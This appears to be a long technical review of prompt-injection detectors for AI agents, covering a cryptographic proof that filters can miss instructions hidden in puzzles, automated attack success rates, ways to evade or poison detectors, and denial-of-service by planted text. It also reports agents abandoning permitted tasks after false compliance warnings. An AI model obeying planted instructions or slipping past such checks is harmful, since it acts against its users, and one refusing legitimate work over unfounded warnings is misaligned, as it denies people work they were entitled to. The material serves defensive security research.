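The puzzle is a long calculation with a shortcut. The attacker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

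s = r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r over and over, t times, and dividing by n. Cryptographers believe that anyone who knows only n has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra processors don't help. The attacker knows p and q, so the attacker can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and then finish in a few steps. The rest of the construction goes as follows.

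1. The attacker encrypts the harmful instruction with a key based on s. Together with the puzzle, the result looks like a string of random bits.
2. A program that generates harmless prompts makes random choices between plausible next words. The attacker makes those choices with the string of bits, which produces a prompt that reads like any other.
3. The model recovers the bits from the words, spends the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.
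4. A filter that runs for much less time than t squarings cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Such puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. The filter must run much faster than the model and have no access to the model's internals. Harmless prompts must be varied enough to hide the bits, and the filter must let nearly all of them through. The most demanding assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues build such a model but admit that its behaviour may be contrived.

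Ball and colleagues wrote about harmful requests from users, but their theorem also applies to a classifier that screens tool outputs for a much larger agent, and it rules out a general guarantee for such a classifier. It doesn't show that the models in use can decode hidden puzzles, or that a filter must miss the attacks people actually send. It also doesn't cover a judge as large as the agent. Two further theorems cover slower filters too, but they assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a matching pair of cryptographic keys.

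Ball and colleagues defend the flaw they describe by comparing it to one in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which seemed artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Ethereum flaw was already present in contracts that people used, whereas someone would have to build or train theirs into a model. Ordinary attackers also have simpler options, as the other results here show.

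### How hard the attacks are in practice

The high success rates come from skilled researchers with generous budgets. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports lower success rates for two automated attacks, run on 80 AgentDojo cases with no detector in place. One attack uses the target model's internals to choose a string of tokens. The other, TAP, needs no access to those internals. It has a language model write injections, keeps the best and refines them.

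TAP succeeded in 45% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the token search in 24%. The token search did no worse when random guesses replaced its calculations. At least with this token search, full access to the model was therefore less useful than skill at writing attacks.

Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in under 5% of runs. GPT-5 often returned a question to the user instead of acting, which stopped attacks that needed it to act without the user's input. But with four attempts per case, one version of TAP succeeded at least once in 30% of cases. The 30% figure is the better measure of the danger because an attacker needs only one success.

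That figure is also the one to compare with the 75% that Nasr and colleagues reached against GPT-5 Mini without a detector. They attacked a smaller model and allowed up to 800 queries, while TAP's settings allowed roughly a hundred candidates in each attempt. The gap suggests how much a test's result can depend on the number of tries the attacker gets.

The attacker's model also made a large difference. Hofer and colleagues used TAP to write injections meant to work across many tasks. When they switched the model writing the injections from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5, success rose from 11% to 45% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. Some attacker models refused to help, and a few produced injections that included warnings to the agent not to trust them. Describing the work as a security test reduced the refusals.

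In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that under 1% of attacks reused from a public human competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an attacker from teams of agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts. This attacker could reliably make even these models follow planted instructions, and every model they tested resisted less as the attacker became more capable.

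That test provides limited evidence about detectors for two reasons. Google's researchers switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so the attacker had no detector to evade. The planted instructions were also for harmless but unrelated tool calls, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring task. A model might follow one of those and still refuse to send money to a stranger.

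### The defenders' replies

Defenders can retrain a detector whenever someone finds a new attack. Retraining a small classifier takes little compute, and it stops attackers who copy published attacks. But it has a poor record against attackers who adapt. Against Meta SecAlign, an agent model trained to resist injections, 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed. Only training that kept searching for new attacks gave real protection there, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. DataSentinel's developers did search for attacks during training, but this evidently didn't prepare it for an injection containing a request for the key.

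The progress of frontier models is the best evidence for retraining. The static attacks of 2024 had stopped working on new models by mid-2025, and attacks by people now seem to be becoming less effective too. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenders may need to run automated attacks on their own systems continually. An operator could do the same for a detector, but would have to keep its automated attacker as capable as real attackers and check after each round of retraining that false alarms had not risen.

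Another response is to keep the detector secret. Nasr and colleagues' results on MELON give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. Against a Llama agent, their search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with full details of how it worked. The people in their competition beat every defence without knowing which ones they faced, or whether there were any.

An attacker can also practise on a different detector. Hackett and colleagues used the freely available Protect AI v2 to find the most influential words in each injection, then changed those words to attack Microsoft's closed detector. This improved seven of eight attack methods, by up to ten percentage points. Some attacks transfer less well. When Hofer and colleagues tried token strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under 2% succeeded. Secrecy slows some attackers,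 and hiding a detector's scores and explanations has little downside for the operator, but it is unreliable protection, especially for a team that uses a public detector at its default settings.

Limits on queries would have to be very strict to stop these attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 20 and 46 queries with a detector in place, and the attacks on web agents needed at most ten rounds. A limit that low would hinder ordinary customers, and an attacker could get around it by spreading the queries over several accounts.

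An attacker's main difficulty is often getting feedback. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant can't see the detector's score and may learn only that the attack failed. The high success rates above all come from attackers who had more feedback than this. But an attacker who can subscribe to the same product can test injections on a private account and send the stranger only the finished one. It may still fail because the stranger's files and requests are different. Against GPT-5, the injections that Hofer and colleagues designed for many tasks never worked in a workplace where the attacker hadn't practiced.

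The remaining argument for detectors is that they make attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this, since detectors do stop unsophisticated attacks. In their tests with Gemini, adding a detector raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 20 and 46, which is a small increase for a program that writes its own attempts. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, an average run of TAP, one such program, took about 36 minutes for a single task, or 2.4 hours for an injection meant to work on many.

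Expertise is a higher barrier for now. Researchers rarely release their attack programs, for fear of misuse, and Kurakin and colleagues found that the one reproducible open-source program had very little success even against older models. This barrier will probably fall as general-purpose models get better at writing injections. The effort per victim also depends on whether an attacker can reuse an injection. A day spent perfecting one is a lot of work to steal a single $50 payment, but little work per victim if the injection works on every customer of the same assistant.

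## What happens after a flag, and what it costs the user's task

A detector only raises a flag, and the program that runs the agent has to act on it. The table shows five possible responses when a detector flags the file containing the user's bill.

| Response | If the file holds only the real bill | If the file also holds a planted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The bill stays unpaid | The agent makes no transfer, but the bill stays unpaid |
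| Drop the whole output | The agent continues without the amount or the account number | The agent loses the bill along with the injection |
| Remove the suspect passage | The agent may lose a line it needed | The agent can pay the bill, provided the program cut the right text |
| Add a warning | The agent has all the data but may hesitate to use it | The agent reads the injection and has to resist it |
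| Ask a person | The user answers an unnecessary question | The user can refuse the transfer, if they notice it |

Stopping the run or dropping the output can prevent the user's task from being completed, even when the flag is correct. Milder responses preserve more of the user's work but give the attack a better chance of succeeding.

### Stopping the run

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo in 2024 and used it to test Protect AI's classifier in its strictest form, in which one flagged output ended the run. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to about 8%, and utility under attack fell from 50.0% to 21.1%. They concluded that the detector raised too many false alarms.

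In the main comparison of *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), the detector reduces benign utility from 83.0% to 41.5%. The 83.0% comes from a newer run of GPT-4o without a detector, but the other figures match the 2024 results. The undefended agent of 2024 completed 69.0% of its tasks, so the detector lowered benign utility by about 28 percentage points then, not 42. The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison, with new runs both with and without the detector. Benign utility fell from 83.0% to 40.5%, and the success rate of a slightly different attack fell from 34.2% to 14.0%.

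Two other teams ran similar tests. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, used Protect AI's classifier. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, used a classifier built on the same underlying model, DeBERTa. (*AgentSentry* is a different system from *Agent-Sentry*, and a different Zhang and colleagues studied task tampering.) The teams used different attacks, so the attack figures are comparable only within a row.

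| Source | Agent's model | Benign utility, no detector | Benign utility, with detector | Attack success, no detector | Attack success, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 40.5% | 34.2% | 14.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78.4% | 41.2% | 26.2% | 9.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.2% | 36.1% | 38.9% | 14.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 85.6% | 54.6% | 33.2% | 17.9% |
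| Yu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 39.2% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 34.0% | 22.2% | 5.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 37.1% | 29.8% | 6.3% |

The agents completed between 49% and 86% of their tasks without a detector and between 34% and 55% with one. Llama 3.1 70B lost the least, 15.5 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B lost the most, 46.4. Stronger agents didn't always lose more, since Qwen3-Max completed the most tasks without a detector but lost only 31 points.

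However, a false alarm doesn't always ruin the task. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the classifier interfered with 62 of Qwen3-Max's 97 harmless tasks. Qwen3-Max completed 53 of the 97. Even if those included all 35 tasks without interference, it completed at least 18 despite a false alarm. The agent doesn't need some flagged outputs, such as a confirmation that arrives after its last action.

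A stopped run can also leave a task half done. In Liu's example of the password and the bill, the detector flags the confirmation that the password has changed. If the program stops there, the bill remains unpaid. Restarting the task is harmless in this case, but restarting one that begins with a payment could mean paying twice.

### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose a detector flags each harmless output with probability p, independently of the others. All n outputs of a task then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

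1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Liu's replay of AgentDojo can test this formula because it counts both the flagged outputs and the tasks they belong to. The 97 tasks produced 339 harmless outputs, about 3.5 each.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Tasks with a false alarm, predicted | Tasks with a false alarm, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
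| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 21% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% |

The prediction is close for Protect AI v2, which raised 102 false alarms across 67 tasks, but too high for PIGuard, which raised 100 across 58. PIGuard's false alarms cluster, so more of them fall in tasks that already have one. This is probably because an agent often calls the same tool several times in one task, and a detector that flags one output for its format will flag the next one too.

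Differences in task length also make the formula predict too many affected tasks, because it uses the average length for all of them. But that error is the same for every detector tested on the same tasks, so it can't explain the gap between PIGuard and Protect AI v2.

Even a low false-positive rate disrupts many longer tasks. At a rate of 1%, a task with 50 outputs has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

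The formula treats every false alarm as fatal, which is Liu's convention too. If a false alarm ruins the task only with probability c, the chance of losing the task becomes

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ.

If a task involves 50 outputs and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate, 39% of tasks are lost when every false alarm ruins the task, but only about 5% are lost when one false alarm in ten does. Choosing a milder response to flags can therefore save as many tasks as cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth.

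### Dropping the output

The program can replace a flagged output with a short notice that it has omitted the data, and let the agent continue instead of ending the run. The agent can then try another tool, do the parts of the task that don't depend on the missing data, or tell the user what it couldn't read. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, tests Prompt Guard 2 this way, following the set-up from *AgentDyn*.

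Continuing the run after a flag helps only if the agent can complete the task without the flagged output. In *AgentDyn*, every task depends on instructions in a tool output. Agents completed no tasks with Protect AI's classifier, even though a flag did not end the run, because a notice replaced the instructions they needed. Even a correct flag removes all the legitimate text around the injection, so one planted line can make the agent lose a long email thread.

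Dropped outputs are also harder to notice than stopped runs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new detection techniques, warns that false alarms silently make agents less useful, which operators find harder to spot than a detector that blocks too little. A stopped run leaves an error that someone can count, but an agent that continues without one of five emails may write a summary that looks complete.

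### Warning the agent or asking a person

A program can also pass the flagged text to the agent with a warning attached. *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists this option alongside blocking, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses this kind of design. A false alarm then does little to disrupt the user's task, because the agent still has the data. If the flag is right, the agent has only the warning to help it resist the injection.

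General warnings have done little to stop attacks. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool outputs lowered attack success only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues marked all outside text with delimiters, GPT-4o's average attack success rate barely changed, from 26.2% to 27.3%. A warning about one particular output may work better than a general one, but neither group tested that.

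In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), a guard model examines the screenshot and code of each web page while the agent chooses its next action. If the guard rejects the page, the action goes ahead only if a person explicitly authorises it, and otherwise the task ends. A false alarm interrupts the person once, and they may know things that no detector can read from the page, such as whether they owe money to a particular account.

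If a detector has a false-positive rate of p, a task with n harmless outputs produces np unnecessary questions on average. With Protect AI v2 on AgentDojo, that is about one per task. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would average one unnecessary question for every two tasks with 50 harmless outputs each.

Asking the user to review flagged outputs can also fail when injections are rare, because most flags are then false alarms. In the earlier example with one injection per 10,000 outputs, a good detector raised about 122 false alarms for every injection it caught. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless outputs in a row may approve the next one without reading it. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so asking for approval has the same effect as stopping.

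### Removing only the suspect passage

Removal is meant to delete the injection and keep the rest of the text. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this by prompting an ordinary language model, without further training.

1. The program sends the tool output to the model and asks whether it contains an injection.
2. If so, the model copies out the injected text.
3. The program takes the words of that copy and searches the tool output for the same words in the same order. It allows any characters between them, because the model's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation.
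4. The program deletes the matching text and gives the rest to the agent.

The search in step 3 could remove too little or too much. If the model changes a word while copying, the program finds no match and the injection stays. If the copy joins words from two distant places, the match includes everything between them, and the program may delete text the agent needs.

Neither problem did much damage on AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues tested four static attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent in 629 cases, and counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the four worked.

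| Defence | False-positive rate | Injected outputs missed | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
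| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

With the three stronger models, agents under attack completed more tasks with the defence than without it, because they neither followed the injection nor lost the data around it. Shi and colleagues don't report benign utility for this comparison, but the loss was probably small, since by the compounding formula a 0.6% false-positive rate would cause a false alarm in only about 2% of AgentDojo's tasks.

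In the best of these results, GPT-4.1 missed only about one injected output in 800 as a guard, even though it carried out more than half of the attackers' goals when it ran as an undefended agent. *BrowseSafe++* also found that models were better at recognising injections than at resisting them.

A guard's accuracy depends on the model's size and prompt. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the injected outputs until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean outputs. When they let it reason before answering, it missed 76% of injected outputs instead. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors.

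Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, an automated attacker that rewrites attack templates according to how well they work. The five best templates it found against the defended agent succeeded in 0.3% of cases. However, the same templates succeeded in only 37% of cases against an agent with no defence, compared with 70% for templates that AgentVigil had developed on undefended agents. The search had produced poor attacks, so the test is weak evidence of what a stronger attacker could do.

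### Rewriting the output

Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose the Sanitizer, a model that receives the user's request and the tool output, then rewrites the output in its original format without any unrelated instructions to the agent. The agent sees only the rewritten version. This method avoids the matching problem because it has no separate step for finding and cutting a passage, but every harmless output also passes through a model that could drop a line or change a figure.

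On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded in the main test, and utility under attack was 69.2%. Benign utility was 74.1% in that test and 67.7% in the appendix, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. The defense therefore reduced benign utility, but far less than Protect AI's classifier did.

The Sanitizer supposedly raised no false alarms, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked for other reasons for the loss. They found nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer, in at least two of three runs. In seven, the agent had all the information it needed but made a mistake. In the other two, the Sanitizer had removed necessary content, which is hard to reconcile with a false-alarm rate of zero. The seven mistakes may not be pure chance, since chance mistakes should be about as common without the Sanitizer.

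The contrast with a classifier was greater on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark to which Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks. Neither defence let any attack through.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 6.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% |

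Yu and colleagues have a model pick out what to keep instead of what to remove. Before a tool call, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. After the call, it extracts only the data that fits. An agent that needs an email address from a contact record gets only the address, not the comments field where an attacker might have written instructions.

An agent that has to summarise an email needs all of its text, so Yu and colleagues added a second check. A model reads the text, and if the text leads it to call a tool, the program has the model remove the words that caused the call. With both steps, even the most effective attack succeeded in at most about 0.5% of cases. But benign utility fell from 83.5% to 45.4% with Qwen3-32B and from 49.5% to 28.9% with Llama 3.1 70B. The second check often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted it. Removing text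 can therefore reduce utility too, here by about as much as the classifier did.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can also let false data through. If an attacker plants a false email address for the doctor the user wants to pay, it would pass because it has the right format and the payment needs no unexpected tool. The false refund total in the marketplace example would pass for the same reason.

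### One detector with two responses

Most comparisons change the detector and the response together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Zhang and colleagues kept the detection method fixed and varied only the response.

AgentSentry tests whether a passage in a tool output is causing the agent's next action. After a tool returns, it runs the agent's next decision several times without executing any action. One run replaces the user's request with a question about whether the tool output is trying to direct the agent. Another uses the user's real request but deletes the passages that the answer identifies. If the planned action disappears, those passages probably caused it. AgentSentry then removes them, has the agent choose again and continues the task.

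On 560 attacked office cases with Qwen3-Max, this version let no attacks succeed, and the agent completed 92.3% of the user's tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested the same detection but ended the run at each alarm. Still no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 55.4% of the tasks. Ending the run therefore lost 207 more tasks, most of them after a correct flag.

This is the best available evidence that the response matters as much as the detector. It comes from one model and one of AgentDojo's workplaces, and removal worked well partly because the injections were separate passages that the program could cut out cleanly. In another test with longer tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Two adaptive attacks that presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact also succeeded, because AgentSentry looks for text that directs the agent and doesn't check whether a plausible value is true.

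AgentSentry also slows the agent. The average time on harmless tasks rose from 17 to 38 seconds because AgentSentry has to repeat decisions to check that nothing is wrong. It interfered with only two to five of the 97 harmless tasks, depending on the agent's model.

### Flawed benchmarks and a harder attack

Near-perfect results made Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspicious of the benchmarks, including those where their own Sanitizer did well. They found two problems in AgentDojo that distort measurements of how much a defence interferes with the user's task.

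Some injections overwrite the text that the agent needs. When the attacker's passage replaces the items and amounts on a bill, no defence can recover them, and the task fails even if the agent ignores the attack. This probably explains the run described at the start, in which the agent resisted the injection but found little in the file beyond a heading. The benchmark also marks some completed tasks as failures. One task asks the agent to send a colleague a summary, and the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an extra message counts as a failure even if the summary arrived.

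After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these cases, the undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The correction should help defenses that remove flagged text more than those that stop the agent, because removal can save a task only if the original data is still there.

Other benchmarks had worse problems. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them, then counts their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

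Bhagwatkar and colleagues then built a harder three-stage test, which moves to the next stage only if the previous attack fails. The first stage uses one of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The second presents the injection as trustworthy-looking metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In the third, a language model given information about how the defence works revises the attack over ten rounds. The table gives the results for AgentDojo's Slack workplace, where each stage adds to the share of successful attacks.

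| Defence | Standard attack | Added by disguised attacks | Added by adaptive attacks | Total attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor lost most of its protection in the second stage, before the attacker had adapted to it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that PromptArmor depends more on suspicious wording than the Sanitizer does, since the Sanitizer has to produce a complete clean version of the text and explain what it removed. The decoy may also have contributed, because a model that copies out the obvious injection can leave the disguised one in place.

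The comparison favours the Sanitizer somewhat, because its developers designed the attacks and ran the rival defence. Even so, nearly a third of the attacks beat it within ten rounds, a far smaller limit than the 800 queries Nasr and colleagues allowed. An incomplete removal is also more dangerous than an unnecessary stop, because the agent keeps working with text that still contains an injection but that the program has treated as clean.

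### When the agent is safe because it does nothing

A detector that stops an agent from acting at all also stops it from carrying out attacks. On τ-bench, Protect AI's classifier stopped every attack, but the agent could complete only 7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. Judged by attack success rate alone, the classifier would look like a perfect defence.

The same thing can happen without a detector. AgentDojo's tool filter has the agent's model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, so that an injection can't make the agent call the others. With GPT-4o, the agent still completed 72% of harmless tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the filter with Qwen3-Max, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 6 of 97 harmless tasks, probably because the filter had withheld tools it needed.

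Training a model to resist injections can also make it largely stop using tools, including those the user needs. In 2026, an independent researcher trained several open models this way and counted a model as resistant if it did not make the attacker's tool call. Mistral Nemo's resistance rose by 82 percentage points. The researcher then gave it 89 prompts with no injection. It had called a tool on 65 of them before training, but did so on only one afterwards. A Llama model given the same kind of training increased its resistance from 22% to 84% and still acted on all 89 clean prompts, so training can increase resistance without making a model inactive.

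Yu and colleagues propose dividing the attack success rate by utility under attack, which gives the number of successful attacks per completed task. If a defence stopped runs at random, both rates would fall by the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same. Applied to the results of Zhang and colleagues, the ratio makes the DeBERTa classifier look much less useful:

| Agent's model | Attacks per completed task, no detector | Attacks per completed task, with detector |
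|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | 0.59 |

With Qwen3-Max, the classifier nearly halved the attack success rate but reduced the number of completed tasks by about the same proportion, so the user still faced about as many successful attacks per completed task. Some of the lost tasks failed because correct flags also removed the user's data, so the classifier was not flagging at random.

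The ratio can miss lost work, because it is zero whenever no attack succeeds, however little the agent does. On τ-bench, it would be the same for the classifier and the Sanitizer. Running the same tasks without any attack shows the difference and costs little. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with GPT-4o cost about $4.

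## How an attacker can use the detector to stop the agent

In the tests so far, the attacker wanted the agent to do something, such as send money, so a halted run counted as a failed attack. But an attacker who only wants to stop the agent succeeds when the detector halts the run. For example, someone who can edit the file with the user's bill could add a crude injection that any detector would recognise. The detector would correctly flag the file, the program would end the run, and the bill would stay unpaid, which is a denial of service.

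Better detection makes this attack more reliable. If the detector flags the planted text with probability d and every flag ends the run, then

P(attacker's action succeeds) = (1 − d) × P(agent complies, given that the text passed)

P(run ends) = d.

Raising d from 82% to 99% makes a theft about 94% less likely, but it also raises the chance of a halt from 82% to 99%. An attacker who wants a halt can make the injection obvious, so d can be close to 1 even for a detector that misses most subtle injections. The attacker doesn't need hundreds of queries or a program that rewrites failed attempts.

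Liu's tests suggest this would be easy. Horizon-Labs flagged every injection planted in τ-bench's product names, which a marketplace seller could write. If a flag ended the run, any of those injections would have ended a customer's task. A seller could stop agents from comparing its product with cheaper ones this way, and a rival could do similar damage by planting an injection in a review.

*ChatInject* (2025), which tests injections that imitate chat formatting, points out that dropping the whole flagged output instead of ending the run can still stall the agent.

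### Agents that stop without a detector

Attackers can also stop an agent that has no detector. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes notices planted in web pages that make an agent repeat the same action endlessly or abandon its task, for example by claiming that the site has an error. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) shows that in systems that answer from retrieved documents, one risky-looking document can make safety-trained models refuse harmless questions. The document contains no injected instruction, and it works on models unfamiliar to the attacker because different models refuse similar kinds of content.

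AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) measures utility under attack, which includes both the losses that attacks cause on their own and those that a detector causes. The 2024 results for GPT-4o allow a rough separation of the two. Attacks reduced the number of completed tasks by 28% without a detector, and by 49% when Protect AI's classifier halted the run at each flag. Few attacks got past the classifier, so halts probably account for most of the 49% loss. These attacks were meant to hijack the agent, and an attacker who tried to trigger halts instead could cause more of them.

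An agent's own caution can stop it, just as a detector can. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false compliance warnings in material that agents had to read for 51 tasks. The warnings were labeled unverified in their own text, and the official records still allowed the action. The table shows how often an agent completed a task without the false warning but failed it with the warning present.

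| Agent's model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious prompt told the agent to stop and report to the user at any sign of a warning, hold or restriction. Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so an operator who tested the cautious prompt without an attacker would have seen no drop in completed tasks. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, but the increase for Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

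### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker can also trigger a detector with harmless-looking text that isn't an injection. The operator may take the alert for an ordinary false alarm and make the detector less strict or switch it off. If the text were an obvious injection, the operator would recognize the attack and could find and delete the text.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested deliberate false alarms on models that screen users' requests. They considered four kinds of attacker:

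- An attacker with full access to the safeguard's parameters adds text to the victim's requests.
- An attacker adds text in the same way but can only send queries to the system and read the replies.
- An attacker poisons the data for fine-tuning a model, so that it refuses harmless requests.
- An attacker poisons the data so that the model refuses requests containing a trigger phrase, then adds the phrase to the victim's requests.

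The attacker adds text by changing a prompt template on the victim's computer, for example through phishing or a software flaw. A search program generates this text by starting with an obviously harmful request and changing it until it is short and no longer obviously harmful but still causes a refusal. The table shows some of the results.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Limits on wording | Position in the request | Average length | Harmless requests blocked |
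|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | English words only | End | 30 characters | 97.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | English words, none toxic | End | 49 characters | 97.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | English words, none toxic | Random | 57 characters | 81.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | None | End | 12 characters | 85.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | None | Random | 12 characters | 51.3% |
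| GPT-4o | Queries only | None | End | 16 characters | 15.5% |

The strings tended to be meaningless, so someone reading the template might find them odd but not alarming. Two existing defences against adversarial text made the safeguard almost useless, lowering its detection rate below 30% and raising its false-positive rate above 10%.

These results come from an older content-safety model that flags harmful requests rather than prompt injections. The attack strings also don't transfer well to very different models. Strings that Zhang and colleagues developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%.

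An attacker who plants text in a tool output usually can't edit the user's prompt template, so the figures for random positions are more relevant. The attack also worked less well on long requests, and a long web page might dilute the planted string in the same way. But the string would be diluted much less if the detector scored each segment separately.

Newer tests show the same weakness in other kinds of guard. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to harmless photographs so that guard models would block any request that included them. (This is not the Shi team that built PromptArmor.) The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four guard models, even though the attacker didn't know what users would write alongside the image. However, the attacker needed access to the guard's weights, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that the altered images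 worked on other guards only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. An operator of a closed guard is therefore less vulnerable to this attack than one who uses a public model.

The closest evidence for injection detectors comes from *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, which tests probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections, so an attacker could probably cause a false alarm with formatting alone. Adding such texts to the training data, labelled as harmless, reduced the rate to 3% to 16% in familiar applications. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Better training can therefore make false alarms harder to cause, but an attacker can still trigger the detector by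 planting a real injection.

Attackers can also exploit retraining. Some developers collect new attacks, have a language model write variations and retrain their classifier on the results. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes slipping harmless questions into this process so that the classifier, Llama Guard 4, learned to treat them as attacks. Poisoning 1% of the training data with 18 planted submissions made the classifier flag every harmless question in a chosen format, such as JSON or YAML. In another test, it flagged 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT but under 12% of those that mentioned rival assistants.

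Llama Guard 4 screens users' requests, but an injection detector with a learned bias against JSON would flag a large share of tool outputs. An operator who checked false alarms on ordinary traffic after retraining would quickly notice this bias, but a bias against one company's name would be much harder to spot. Huang and colleagues also point out that frequent false alarms may force the defender to loosen the threshold, which lets more real attacks through.

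### The Claude refusal string

For several months, one line of text on a web page could end a session with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude's safety classifiers can stop a reply partway through, and applications need to handle the interruption. To let developers test this, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* provided a string that always caused a refusal. The string triggered the refusal mechanism, not an injection detector, but the effect on an agent that read it was the same as when a detector flags text and halts the run.

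The string kept working as long as it stayed in the conversation, because each new prompt includes the earlier conversation. Anthropic's documentation tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that a single planted copy could cause a lasting outage if an application stored its conversations and replayed them.

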